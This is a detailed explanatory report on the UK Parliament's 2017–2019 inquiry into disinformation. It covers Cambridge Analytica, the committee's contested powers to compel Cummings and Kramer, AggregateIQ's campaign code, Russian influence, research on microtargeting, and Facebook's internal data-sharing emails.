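# The UK Parliament's Inquiry into Disinformation and "Fake News", 2017–2019

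## How the inquiry began and how it compelled evidence

The UK House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, investigated disinformation between September 2017 and July 2019. Disinformation is false or manipulated information that someone creates and shares to deceive, whether to cause harm or for political, personal or financial gain, unlike misinformation, which is false information that people share inadvertently. The committee set out to study "fake news" but spent much of its time on Facebook, the political data company Cambridge Analytica, and the limits of its own power to make people answer questions.

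A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines one government department's policy area. It takes evidence, mostly in public, and makes recommendations that do not bind the government. The committee running this inquiry had eleven members when it finished: five Conservatives, five from Labour and one from the Scottish National Party. A select committee cannot fine a company or search an office, so it relies on what witnesses tell it and what papers it can get.

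### The Cambridge Analytica scandal

Facebook lets outside developers build apps that request data and functions from it through an interface called an API. Until Facebook tightened the rules in 2014 and 2015, an app could collect information about the people who installed it and about their Facebook friends who had not. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used this access to build a personality quiz called "thisisyourdigitallife". According to CJR's *British parliament drops the kid gloves in Facebook fight* (2018), the quiz gave Kogan data on 50 million users, which then went to Cambridge Analytica, part of the British group SCL, in breach of Facebook's rules. CJR reported that the company had allegedly built psychological profiles of voters from some of the data and may have used them to target messages during the 2016 US presidential race.

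Harry Davies of The Guardian first reported the harvesting on 11 December 2015, in an article about Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later confirmed to the MPs that three senior managers at Facebook had exchanged emails about the harvesting earlier in 2015. In March 2018 Carole Cadwalladr of The Observer published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and the affair became an international scandal. Facebook maintains that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not know of the breach until then.

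The list of papers in UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* dates the start of the inquiry to 15 September 2017. Collins first wrote to Zuckerberg that October, about Russian-linked accounts. He wrote again on 20 March 2018, and Facebook's handling of data became central to the inquiry. The committee also changed the inquiry's title from "fake news" to "Disinformation and 'fake news'", because people had begun to use "fake news" for any report they disliked. It gave President Trump as an example.

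The committee published an interim report on 29 July 2018, and the government responded on 23 October. The MPs thought the response thin and repeated many of the recommendations that ministers had left unanswered. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published its final report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), on 18 February 2019, and the government responded on 9 May. In all, the committee held 23 oral evidence sessions, heard 73 witnesses, asked them over 4,350 questions and received more than 170 written submissions.

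### How a committee summons people and papers

Most witnesses come because a committee invites them. If someone declines, the committee can make a formal order, because the House delegates to it the power to "send for persons, papers and records" (quoted by the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament). A committee cannot punish anyone who disobeys, so it reports the refusal to the House, which may issue its own order or refer the case to the Committee of Privileges. That committee considers whether the person has committed a contempt of Parliament and proposes a penalty.

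Contempt has no fixed definition. In a November 2018 letter to lawyers in California, the committee relied on Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. Erskine May treats any act or omission that obstructs a committee's work as contempt, and lists disobeying an order as an example. The committee added that nobody can appeal against such an order. Past penalties include prison, fines and admonishment (a formal reprimand), though the House now uses these powers sparingly. In October 2016 the House admonished two witnesses who had misled this committee's predecessor.

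A committee can do very little to compel a person who does not mind a reprimand, and even less if that person is abroad, because its order has no practical force until they enter the UK. Collins said in 2018 that Zuckerberg might receive a summons on his next visit to Britain, in effect conceding that he could do nothing until then.

### Zuckerberg and the Grand Committee

Zuckerberg made no such visit. Facebook staff answered Collins's letters, and in the autumn of 2018 Collins tried to make it politically harder for Zuckerberg to stay away by inviting other parliaments to join. Collins wrote to him on 31 October and 7 November, and the resulting "International Grand Committee" wrote on 19 November. The MPs counted three refusals from Zuckerberg.

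The Grand Committee met in London on 27 November 2018. Its 24 members came from Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Ireland, Latvia, Singapore and the UK, and together represented 447 million people. They took evidence for seven hours and signed a set of principles on regulating technology platforms. Richard Allan, Facebook's vice president of policy solutions and a member of the House of Lords, answered for the company. The Grand Committee had no more legal power than the UK committee alone to make Mark Zuckerberg come from California, but the final report used some of Allan's answers as evidence against Facebook.

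### Cummings

Dominic Cummings refused to appear before the committee even though he lived in Britain. He had directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum, and the committee wanted to ask him about data and the campaign. It invited him, then ordered him to attend, and on 5 June 2018 reported his refusal to the House of Commons. Two days later the House ordered him to undertake, by 6pm on 11 June, to appear on or before 20 June (UK Parliament, 2018). He did not, and on 28 June the House referred the matter to the Committee of Privileges.

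That committee found two contempts, PoliticsHome reported, one for defying the select committee and one for defying the House. It accepted that the evidence was relevant and that Cummings's absence had significantly interfered with the inquiry. It ruled out recommending prison. According to The Herald, it also said that the case raised further questions about whether the House could enforce its powers. The government brought a motion to approve the report before the Commons on 2 April 2019, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Privileges Debate* (2019). The House admonished Cummings, and he faced no further penalty. He later became chief adviser to the prime minister. In October 2026 he gave evidence to a different committee, the Lords Constitution Committee, for *The UK’s constitutional safeguards* (2026).

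### Kramer and the Six4Three documents

The committee succeeded in compelling evidence only once, from Ted Kramer, who was visiting London for a few days. Kramer was managing director of Six4Three, an American company whose app, Pikinis, searched Facebook for photographs of people in swimwear and needed data about users' friends. When Facebook cut off access in April 2015, Six4Three sued in California, alleging that Facebook had lured developers with data and then withdrawn it. During the suit, Facebook had to disclose internal emails and memos.

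Two court orders covered these papers, and press accounts tend to confuse them. Early in the case, both sides agreed to a protective order that barred lawyers from showing documents Facebook marked "Highly Confidential" even to their own client's directors. Then, after a hearing in October 2018, the judge sealed some of the exhibits Six4Three had filed from public view. The California Court of Appeal later explained in *Six4Three, LLC v. Facebook, Inc* (2020) that the protective order was the one that bound Kramer.

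The fullest account of what followed is a court filing, Six4Three's *Plaintiff’s Brief in Response to November 20, 2018 Order* (2018). Kramer met Cadwalladr in London in May 2018 and again in California in August, when she said she would like to raise the case with Collins. Kramer agreed to talk to him. On 1 October Kramer emailed Collins a summary of the public filings. On 3 November Collins, who had heard about the documents from Cadwalladr, asked for the documents themselves. Kramer replied that the protective order barred him from sharing them, and that he would have to notify Facebook if Collins ordered him to produce them.

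On 19 November Kramer landed in London for what he said was unrelated business. His email already contained an order from the committee to hand over unredacted copies of Six4Three's opposition to a Facebook motion, with related papers, by 5pm the next day. Six4Three's lawyers told the committee that Kramer could not comply, and told Facebook about the order. They also discovered that Kramer, as administrator of the company's Dropbox account, had access to Highly Confidential files. They began moving the files out, not knowing that Dropbox had already copied them to his laptop. On 20 November the Californian judge, V. Raymond Swope, told the parties to explain what authority the committee had, and suspended any handover in the meantime.

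At nine the next morning the Serjeant at Arms, the officer who carries out the House's orders, followed Kramer into his hotel lobby and served him with a second order, with a deadline of eleven. Kramer let the deadline pass. The committee met at eleven and reported him to the House in a report published at 2.30pm, which is listed in the official record as the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *6th Special Report* (2018).

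Kramer then went to Parliament alone, without calling his lawyers. He spent two hours in Collins's office. By his account, Collins and his staff told him that he was in contempt and could face fines and possibly prison. According to the filing, "Mr. Kramer panicked." He searched the Dropbox folder on his laptop by keyword, copied files whose names looked relevant onto a USB stick without opening them, and gave the stick to Collins, who had watched him do it. A day later the committee wrote that it was dropping the contempt proceedings. When Six4Three's lawyers found out and asked Collins to return the papers unread, he replied that he had already looked at them.

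In its final report, the committee describes the step in a few sentences, calling it "unusual, but lawful" and stating that Kramer complied with the order rather than risk a finding of contempt. The two accounts agree on the threat and its effect. That passage omits the earlier correspondence and Cadwalladr's part in it, which show that the committee knew what it wanted, and who held it, well before Kramer boarded his flight. It remains unclear how the committee learned which hotel he was in. Kramer said that he had given the address only to Cadwalladr. She declined to comment, and Citizen Digital, carrying a CNN report, noted that the filing contained no evidence that she had passed it on.

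Some of the press coverage was more dramatic than either account. Computer Weekly's *Unprecedented actions by Commons committee augur badly for Facebook* reported that the Serjeant "effectively arrested" Kramer and marched him to Parliament, and CJR also reported that the Serjeant escorted him there. Six4Three's statement that he walked in by himself is more credible, because the company had every reason to tell the Californian court that its director had no choice.

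### What the Californian courts did

At a hearing on 30 November, Swope called what had happened "unconscionable" and ordered Kramer to surrender his laptop to a forensic examiner, according to Fortune's *Six4Three Exec Ordered to Surrender Laptop After Facebook Leak* (2018). He did not find Kramer in contempt. Kramer's lawyers asked to leave the case, but Swope refused to let them go until the matter was resolved. Collins, meanwhile, quoted from one of the emails at the Grand Committee. On 5 December his committee published about 250 pages, largely about how Facebook granted and withdrew access to data.

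Some months later, Swope found prima facie evidence, meaning enough to stand unless rebutted, that Six4Three had used its lawyers to help commit "a crime or fraud" by leaking the papers. He therefore lifted the usual confidentiality between lawyer and client. The evidence included an email in which a Six4Three lawyer had offered the ICO "extensive evidence" about Facebook's treatment of friends' data, Naked Security's *Court* recounts. Swope concluded that Six4Three and its lawyers had made a concerted effort to pitch the material to Parliament and the media, BloombergQuint reported.

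That ruling weakens the story that Kramer simply lost his nerve, but does not disprove it. The same lawyers had written to the committee three times that week to say that he could not comply. The company could have wanted the documents released, and Kramer could still have been frightened in the MP's office. Either way, the MPs received files that one litigant's side had assembled against Facebook and that Kramer had selected by filename, so they were far from a representative sample of Facebook's records.

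In March 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of Six4Three's lawsuit and an award of $683,417.50 in legal fees to Facebook and its executives (Justia, *Six4Three v. Facebook*, 2025). US law shields platforms from most claims over decisions to publish or withdraw other people's content, and Facebook's terms had allowed it to limit developers' access to data. The judges did not need to decide whether the MPs had interpreted the leaked emails correctly. In *Section 230 Protects Facebook's Decision to Cut Off Sketchy App's API Access*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) remarked that the leak had hurt Facebook without helping Six4Three.

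### Should the committee have overridden the seal?

Collins defended his actions as necessary because Facebook had not said who knew what, and when, about Cambridge Analytica, and he believed the papers were of very high public interest. The Information Commissioner and a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, both told the committee that regulators would want to see them. Collins also argued that Parliament, not an American court, had jurisdiction in the UK.

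American practice gives that position some support. Six4Three's lawyers pointed out to Swope that the US Supreme Court, in a 1987 case about French aircraft makers, had held that a French secrecy law did not stop American courts from ordering companies to hand over documents. Courts in such cases weigh the two countries' interests and consider, among other things, how precise the request is and whether the material is available some other way. Because its own courts reserve the right to override foreign secrecy rules, the United States is badly placed to object in principle when a foreign parliament does the same.

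The objections about fairness are harder to answer. Kramer faced two contradictory commands, each carrying penalties, and had no one in London to appeal to. Facebook was in a similar position. The protective order covered demands from outside bodies, and by Six4Three's reading it required Facebook to contest them in the country they came from, but Britain had no procedure for contesting such a demand. The episode also harms later litigants, since companies disclose internal papers in lawsuits partly because they trust a court to control who reads them. Lawful routes to publication also existed, though they were slow. The Guardian and CNN had asked the Californian court to unseal the papers and failed, but in January 2019 another American court agreed to unseal 135 pages of Facebook documents from a different case.

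No court has decided whether Kramer was under the committee's jurisdiction or would have faced sanctions. The Court of Appeal declined to rule on either question in 2020 because he had already complied. A British court might have had to consider both if he had gone to the airport instead of complying.

### Whether the powers have changed since

Collins drew his own conclusion from the Cummings affair. The committee's powers had been "tested to their limits and found wanting", he said in the DCMS Committee's *Chair comments on the Dominic Cummings Matter of Privilege*, and he asked for new ones in statute. Parliament had been round this before. A joint committee of both Houses recommended legislation in 1999 and another advised against it in 2013, as set out in the Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them?*

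In May 2021 the Committee of Privileges supported legislation and published a draft bill. According to Wired-Gov's summary, the bill would make it a criminal offence to ignore a select committee's summons and leave any fine or prison term to the courts. Having an independent judge hear the case would also have met part of the complaint about fairness. The committee revised its proposals in June 2022, and the government replied that October. UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* records no further steps, and the committee's inquiry closed in May 2024 without a new law.

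The powers are therefore much as they were when Kramer arrived in London. They still work on people and bodies that care about their standing with MPs. In July 2026 the Committee of Privileges found the Charity Commission in contempt for going to court to block critical reports to Parliament, and the regulator apologised "unreservedly", according to Civil Society's *Commission apologises ‘unreservedly’ after being found in contempt of parliament* (2026). That September, select committee chairs opened a review of their committees' core tasks in the Liaison Committee's *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026). Its question on privilege covers how to assure members of the public that they can testify freely and truthfully, but not what to do about witnesses who stay away.

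## Witnesses and campaign files: what they showed about political targeting

Christopher Wylie, Alexander Nix, Aleksandr Kogan and Arron Banks gave evidence to the committee between February and June 2018. Each had a reputation to protect, and they contradicted one another on important points. The MPs could check their accounts only against documents and other people's testimony. The largest set of files the MPs obtained on political targeting was computer code that a security researcher had found on the open internet.

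### The witnesses

Nix, the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, gave evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee a few weeks before the scandal broke. His company sold micro-targeting, which uses data about people to decide which political message each small group should see. Nix presented this as good for voters, who would hear only about the issues they cared about. He said the company matched facts such as what people bought, read and drove with its own large surveys. He denied that any of its data came from Global Science Research (GSR), the company Kogan had set up to sell what his Facebook quiz collected.

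Wylie and Kogan contradicted Nix. Wylie told the MPs in March that algorithms derived from the Facebook data ran inside Ripon, a campaign tool that AggregateIQ (AIQ), a Canadian software and advertising company, had built for SCL. Kogan confirmed in April that he had supplied data. When Nix returned in June, he conceded that he should have answered yes. In its closing letter to MPs, the ICO (2020) dated the contract between GSR and SCL to around 4 June 2014. The data supplied eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters.

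Wylie's other evidence needs more care. He argued that Robert Mercer, the hedge fund billionaire who owned most of Cambridge Analytica, could use the company to get round US campaign finance law by putting $15 million into a service and charging a campaign only $50,000 for it. This was Wylie's interpretation of Mercer's motives. He had also left in 2014, so he knew first-hand how the system began but not how anyone used it in 2016. In *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie*, he responded to the charge that he had managed the GSR project himself. He said that Nix had signed the contract and Kogan had harvested the data, but accepted a share of responsibility.

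The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was harshest about Banks, an insurance businessman who had funded Leave.EU, a rival to the official Vote Leave campaign. MPs asked him whether staff from his company Eldon Insurance had also worked for Leave.EU, and he called the allegation "a flat lie". He and his colleague Andy Wigmore later walked out of the hearing, which the committee saw as an attempt to avoid questions about their meetings at the Russian embassy. That November, openDemocracy's *Arron Banks lied to Parliament* reported, based on hundreds of leaked emails, that insurance staff had frequently worked on the campaign. The ICO found that Eldon and Leave.EU shared employees, projects and at least three directors. In its final report, the committee concluded that Banks and Wigmore had given misleading evidence and had "less than a passing regard for the truth".

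### Banks's customers and his money

The evidence against Banks is strong on staffing but much weaker on whether Leave.EU used insurance customers' data to win the referendum. The ICO objected to three sets of emails. The largest was just over a million emails in 2017, in which Leave.EU sent its own subscribers advertising for insurance from GoSkippy, Eldon's trading name. Leave.EU sent another 49,000, announcing a "sponsorship" deal with GoSkippy, in August 2016, two months after the vote. Only the third set, almost 300,000 emails containing a Leave.EU newsletter, went to Eldon's customers. In February 2019 the ICO fined Leave.EU and Eldon £60,000 each. A tribunal dismissed their appeals, and by October 2020 they had appealed again.

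The committee also wanted to know where Banks got the money for the campaign. In November 2018 the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign finance, referred him to the National Crime Agency because it suspected that he was not the true source of £8 million in loans. The National Crime Agency (2019) examined bank records that the Commission had not used, interviewed Banks and took advice from prosecutors. It found no evidence of an offence. Banks had borrowed the money from Rock Holdings, an Isle of Man company that he ultimately owned, and he was legally entitled to pass it on as an individual. The agency had also received no evidence that a third party had funded the loans.

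openDemocracy's *National Crime Agency finds ‘no evidence’ of crimes* reported the Electoral Commission's response that the decision "allows overseas funds into UK politics". The complaint is about the law, which barred a campaign from taking money directly from an Isle of Man company but let it take the same money from a British owner who had borrowed it.

### AIQ's code

Chris Vickery, whose job at the security company UpGuard is to find exposed data, found AIQ's files through a script that an SCL developer had left public on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code. A note at the top of the script linked it to an AIQ developer. Vickery followed it to AIQ's own unsecured code store and downloaded over 20,000 folders and 113,000 files. He presented them to the committee in May 2018. The MPs gave the full set to the ICO and commissioned 89up, a communications agency, to analyse it.

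The files included Ripon, which AIQ had imported from an internet domain registered to Nix. Much of it was ordinary canvassing software that held voter profiles, planned walking routes and suggested doorstep talking points. It could also pick out narrow groups of voters by personality. Stray debugging logs, the records a program keeps as it runs, showed AIQ importing scores for five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Jeff Silvester, AIQ's chief executive, told the Canadian parliament that these scores had come from Cambridge Analytica. Another system, the "Database of Truth", combined American voter records from sources including the Republican Party and Ted Cruz's campaign.

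The most important folder for the referendum was "Brexit Sync", which held AIQ's code for synchronising personal data from several pro-Brexit clients. Scripts elsewhere in the repository attached Facebook account numbers to the profiles of UK voters. Vickery also found a spreadsheet of names and email addresses for 1,438 people who appeared, from their email providers, to be British.

AIQ had four clients on the Leave side, all of whom approached it independently, according to Silvester. It did advertising work worth £2.9 million for Vote Leave, £625,000 for the youth campaign BeLeave, £100,000 for Veterans for Britain and £32,000 for Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). Vote Leave accounted for 2,529 of the 2,823 adverts.

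Code shows what a programmer built a system to do. Finding out whether anyone ran it on real voters requires the databases it drew on, the logs of the machines that ran it and the records of the advertising accounts. Vickery had only fragments of these, and AIQ kept the full voter databases elsewhere. The committee sometimes failed to distinguish between what AIQ's tools were built to do and whether AIQ had used them. In one paragraph, it wrote that it was unclear whether AIQ had used its tools, and then that the logs showed it had.

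One of those tools collected data from LinkedIn profiles. AIQ's lawyers said that it only opened profiles, so that a local candidate would appear to have viewed them, and that the company never deployed it. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the programmer's comments, which described the tool as a scraper, and with a log suggesting that it ran for eleven days. But the log dates from October 2017, sixteen months after the referendum.

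The committee's most serious suspicion, that AIQ may have used Kogan's data on British people in the referendum, also rested on what AIQ could have done. AIQ had used Kogan's data in American campaigns, and Kogan had collected data on British people too. Facebook had found some overlap between Kogan's data and AIQ's Leave audiences, which its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, attributed to "effectively random chance". The committee left open whether AIQ had used the data in the referendum.

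### What the regulators found

The committee concluded that AIQ, SCL and Cambridge Analytica had a closer relationship than a normal contract would explain. SCL provided about 80% of AIQ's revenue from 2013 to mid-2015. In October 2014, SCL paid Facebook about $270,000 for an AIQ advertising account, and Facebook's records listed an SCL employee as the contact for at least one AIQ account. AIQ's lawyers replied that AIQ was a wholly Canadian company that had written software for SCL and was not associated with SCL.

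In November 2018 the ICO reported unusual "permeability" between AIQ and SCL, but it had no evidence that AIQ was anything other than a separate legal entity, or that SCL or Cambridge Analytica had done data analytics for the referendum campaigns. The committee's conclusion is consistent with this. The committee had shown how closely AIQ and SCL worked together in America, but not that SCL had any part in AIQ's work on the referendum.

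By October 2020 the ICO had reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents, and its closing letter largely answered the question about Kogan's data. His app had collected data on at least a million British Facebook users, but the data he passed to SCL concerned American voters, so the ICO concluded that it could not have been used in the referendum. SCL and GSR seem to have intended to target UK voters in 2014, but they did not go ahead. Cambridge Analytica had done limited work for Leave.EU, analysing the membership data of the UK Independence Party (UKIP).

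The ICO also found no evidence that AIQ had used one referendum client's data on behalf of another. Facebook had initially identified three audiences that both Vote Leave and BeLeave seemed to have used. AIQ said this was a junior employee's mistake, corrected the next day, and the ICO accepted that no adverts had gone out as a result.

The letter made Cambridge Analytica look less formidable than Nix or Wylie had. SCL claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. SCL built its models mostly with free, widely used data science software. The models had some success with people whose data was used to train them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of SCL's own staff doubted them.

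The ICO's evidence was incomplete because some of the devices were damaged or encrypted and several senior figures refused interviews. It could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the MPs' sub-committee on disinformation objected that the letter was narrow and ignored newer evidence, such as a Channel 4 News report on the Trump campaign's efforts to deter African Americans from voting. Other investigators had trouble checking the ICO's work. At a later parliamentary hearing, the MP Kevin Brennan quoted the US Senate Intelligence Committee as saying it could not get Cambridge Analytica's corporate communications because the British authorities had already seized them.

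The best account of what AIQ did in the referendum comes from Canada, where federal and provincial regulators questioned its principals under oath and searched its devices. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019), Vote Leave gave AIQ the names and email addresses of people who had signed up on its websites. AIQ uploaded the list to Facebook, which matched it to user accounts. AIQ could then advertise to those people (a "custom audience") and to others whom Facebook judged similar (a "lookalike audience"). Vote Leave had not told supporters about either use in its privacy notice, so the regulators ruled that AIQ lacked adequate consent under Canadian law. They did not object to the text messages AIQ sent for BeLeave.

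The regulators also found documents showing that AIQ knew SCL was using data from Kogan in America. The poor security that let Vickery in had put the personal information of over 35 million people at risk. AIQ agreed to follow the regulators' recommendations.

The Canadian findings confirm part of what the committee believed, since AIQ handled British people's data and shared it with Facebook. But AIQ used a standard Facebook advertising tool and started from a list of people who had volunteered their details to Vote Leave. Neither regulator found that AIQ had used personality profiles in the referendum.

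### Russia

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee heard evidence of a long-standing Russian campaign to influence British votes. Its interim report cited research by 89up, which counted 261 anti-EU articles from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in the six months before the referendum. 89up estimated that the articles had 134 million potential impressions on social media, compared with 33 million for material shared from Vote Leave's website and 11 million for Leave.EU's. Researchers at Swansea and Berkeley identified 156,252 Russian accounts that tweeted about Brexit and posted over 45,000 messages in the last 48 hours of the referendum campaign.

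These figures count potential impressions, meaning chances for someone to see a post. Many of the people counted may have ignored the posts or had no vote in Britain. The comparison also left out the campaigns' paid adverts, which made up most of AIQ's work for Vote Leave. Some of the committee's own evidence was weaker still. The committee treated a few hundred Russian page views of a government document on Parliament's website as proof of Russian interest in its work.

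Facebook told the MPs that the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg "troll farm" that ran fake accounts, had bought only three adverts, for a total of $0.97, in the days before the EU referendum. The committee reasonably objected that Facebook had left out unpaid posts and had looked only at accounts it already knew from its American investigation.

The MPs also accused Simon Milner, a Facebook policy director, of misleading them. They had asked him whether people in one country had tried to place political adverts in another, and he replied only about British votes. The committee contrasted his answer with a New York Times report on Russian activity in the US election. The report makes his answer look evasive, but it does not show that his statement about Britain was false.

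Two further leads produced little evidence of Russian involvement. In October 2014 a Facebook engineer warned that Russian internet addresses were pulling over 3 billion data points a day through an access key belonging to Pinterest. Facebook gave CNN the engineers' emails to show that they had investigated and found no Russian interference, though the committee doubted that they could have been sure within an hour. Kogan had worked at the University of St Petersburg in 2013 and joined a research project there while he was supplying data to Cambridge Analytica. He described himself as "a name on a grant". The ICO found that someone had used Russian internet addresses to reach systems linked to its investigation, and passed this information to the National Crime Agency. The ICO found no further sign of Russian involvement on SCL's servers.

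The government said in October 2018 that it had seen no evidence of "successful" foreign disinformation in British votes. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible, said this meant that Russia had tried but had not materially affected how people voted. The committee answered that nobody could define success in retrospect, and in February 2019 it called for an independent investigation of the 2014 Scottish referendum, the 2016 EU referendum and the 2017 general election. The government did not set one up. When Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked for an assessment of the EU referendum in 2020, ministers replied it was unnecessary. Three parliamentarians took the matter to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in July 2025 that the UK had not breached the right to free elections.

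### Whether targeting changed votes

Nobody gave the committee an estimate of how many people had voted differently because of a targeted message. Such an estimate would have required showing an advert to some voters at random, withholding it from others and comparing what the two groups did. AIQ tested messages for Vote Leave, but Facebook gave it only totals, such as how often an advert appeared and how many people clicked.

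Researchers have since run experiments on the narrower question of whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues tested adverts about American policy issues and used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom. They compared targeted adverts with two simpler strategies, including showing everyone the advert that had tested best overall. When all the adverts concerned the same policy, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average, though the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues. Matching adverts to more than one characteristic of the viewer had no detectable added benefit, which counts against the idea that persuasion depends on having thousands of data points per voter.

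Conversational AI can tailor its arguments to each person, but this too seems to add little to their persuasiveness. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training the models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalising the arguments had a smaller effect. Both teams measured opinions, not votes, and they did so in surveys, where people pay more attention than they would to an advert in a Facebook feed.

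## Facebook's internal documents and the "digital gangsters" charge

Facebook's software sent Kogan data on people who had never seen his quiz, so he did not have to break into anything to get it. In its last months the committee tried to find out why Facebook had built its platform that way, who had gained from it and how much its executives knew. Its best evidence was the Six4Three documents, internal Facebook papers that Collins had obtained from Ted Kramer. The committee published some of them in December 2018 and more with its final report, which accused Facebook of knowingly breaking the law.

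### How apps got friends' data

Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API in April 2010. Anyone installing an app saw a screen listing the data it requested, and by agreeing they also gave the app access to data about their friends. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), Facebook did not require developers to ask the friends. A developer could collect at least 30 kinds of information about each friend, including birthday, photos, "likes", relationships and work history.

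Users could stop their friends' apps from getting their data, but the setting was on a separate page about apps, which people who used no apps had little reason to open. If they chose to show their posts only to "Friends" on the page called Privacy Settings, they still shared those posts with any app their friends used. By default, Facebook shared everything except religious and political views and what it called "Interested in". Very few people changed the default.

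The FTC charged Facebook in 2011 with deceiving users. Facebook settled that November, and the order became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far people could control their data or who else could get it. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have it assessed by an outside party every two years for 20 years. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, Facebook agreed in the settlement to get users' consent before sharing their data with third parties.

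Apps went on collecting friends' data after the settlement. Richard Allan told the MPs that Zuckerberg and "all of us" knew this, but that Facebook regarded its privacy controls as a form of consent. Ashkan Soltani, who had worked on the FTC's original investigation, disagreed, saying Facebook had repeatedly let developers see personal information contrary to users' settings. The Justice Department's complaint also makes Allan's argument harder to defend. According to the complaint, Facebook put a warning on its privacy page around the time of the settlement that friends could pass users' information to apps, then removed it about four months after the order took effect.

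The committee went further and wrote that the Cambridge Analytica scandal would not have happened if Facebook had fully complied with the order. That is less certain, because Facebook might have satisfied the order by explaining the setting plainly while leaving the default unchanged, and Kogan could then still have collected a great deal of data.

By August 2013 Facebook had decided to close this access. An internal document quoted in the complaint gave privacy as the reason, stating that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. An audit the next month found one app making more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, roughly 33 times its number of monthly users. Facebook announced the change in April 2014. The new version of the API gave developers no data about friends who had not installed their app, but existing apps could use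 the old version until 30 April 2015. Facebook did not tell users about the extra year. Kogan's company signed its contract with SCL about five weeks after the announcement.

### Whitelisting

Facebook also made exceptions for companies it "whitelisted", giving them access that other developers did not have. The committee concluded that these companies kept full access to friends' data after 2015, and it cited a November 2013 email showing that Facebook was managing 5,200 whitelisted apps. That figure cannot be a count of the apps that kept friends' data, because it dates from well before the cut-off and the standard whitelisting contract covered many other functions, such as uploading photos and sending messages.

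The emails show different arrangements for individual companies. In February 2015 Netflix wrote that it would be whitelisted for "all friends, not just connected friends", meaning that it would also see friends who did not use Netflix. The following month Facebook told the taxi company Lyft that its app had access to "All Mutual Friends". The committee listed Airbnb as whitelisted too, but in the email it quoted, Facebook only offered Airbnb a new API and asked whether the company was interested.

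The API offered to Airbnb shared less data than the others. In *Note by Chair and Selected Documents Ordered*, Collins quoted Facebook's explanation of this API to Badoo, a dating company that had complained that losing friends' data would badly damage its apps. Facebook said Badoo would get scrambled codes instead of names for friends who did not use the app. Badoo could then work out who was connected to whom, and so whom to recommend, without learning who those friends were.

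Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) distinguished friends' data from friend lists. Facebook said it had sometimes let developers see a list of a user's friends, with names and profile pictures, but not the friends' private information. It said its extensions were short-term and meant to keep apps working while developers updated them. The distinction between data and lists fits the emails about Netflix, Lyft and Badoo reasonably well.

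This conflicts with what the U.S. Department of Justice alleged seven months later. According to the department, more than two dozen developers, including gaming, retail and technology companies, privately kept the old API after April 2015. Some could still collect friends' "likes", religion, relationship status, education and photos. Facebook had given a few of them access for a test and left it switched on until June 2018. So the committee was right that Facebook had exempted favoured companies from a change it had advertised as a privacy measure, though dozens of companies, not thousands, kept access to friends' data.

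### What Facebook thought of charging

The most quoted emails are about money, and most of them record ideas. On 7 October 2012 Zuckerberg suggested letting developers use Facebook's login and post to Facebook for free, but charging them perhaps $0.10 per user per year to read data, "including friends". They could pay in cash or earn credit by buying adverts, running Facebook's adverts in their own apps, using its payment system or selling goods through its shop.

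Under that scheme, an app with 5 million users would have owed $500,000 a year. If it earned $300,000 of credit through advertising, it would have paid the remaining $200,000 in cash. Zuckerberg expected most developers to earn enough credit to cover the whole fee.

But later that month he told a colleague, Sam Lessin, that it was "not at all clear" the company had a model that would bring in the revenue it wanted. In the same email he doubted that data passing from one developer to another posed much strategic risk, and said he could not think of a case in which it had caused "a real issue for us", though Kogan's sharing of data would cause one less than two years later.

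On 19 November 2012 Zuckerberg told senior executives that he now favoured "full reciprocity and access to app friends for no charge". App friends were friends who also used the app. Under this plan, the 5-million-user app would have owed nothing for ordinary access, but it would have had to let its users share their activity back to Facebook. Zuckerberg still assumed that heavy API users would either pay or face limits, and he said that nothing was final.

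The committee seems to have misread one line of this email. Zuckerberg wanted to tie a new feature for inviting friends to "pulling non-app friends out of friends.get", the function that gave an app a user's list of friends. The committee took this to mean giving developers priority access to people who had not consented. The phrase more naturally means that Facebook would remove non-app friends from the list, much as it did in 2015.

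Charging came up again in September 2013, when Konstantinos Papamiltiadis, who managed Facebook's partnerships with developers, drafted points for a talk to colleagues. Facebook would find apps it did not want to share data with and revoke permissions from those that bought no mobile adverts. The others would have to spend "$250k a year to maintain access to the data". That was half the fee Zuckerberg had suggested for the 5-million-user app, but 25 times the $10,000 that an app with 100,000 users would have owed under his scheme.

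The committee wrote that by then the link between spending and access was "set in stone", but the email alone does not prove that. The Justice Department also described the $250,000 threshold. It alleged only that Facebook had "considered" a slightly different version, in which Facebook would ask the bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data and cut off everyone else. Facebook said that it had explored several models and chosen one that did not require developers to buy advertising.

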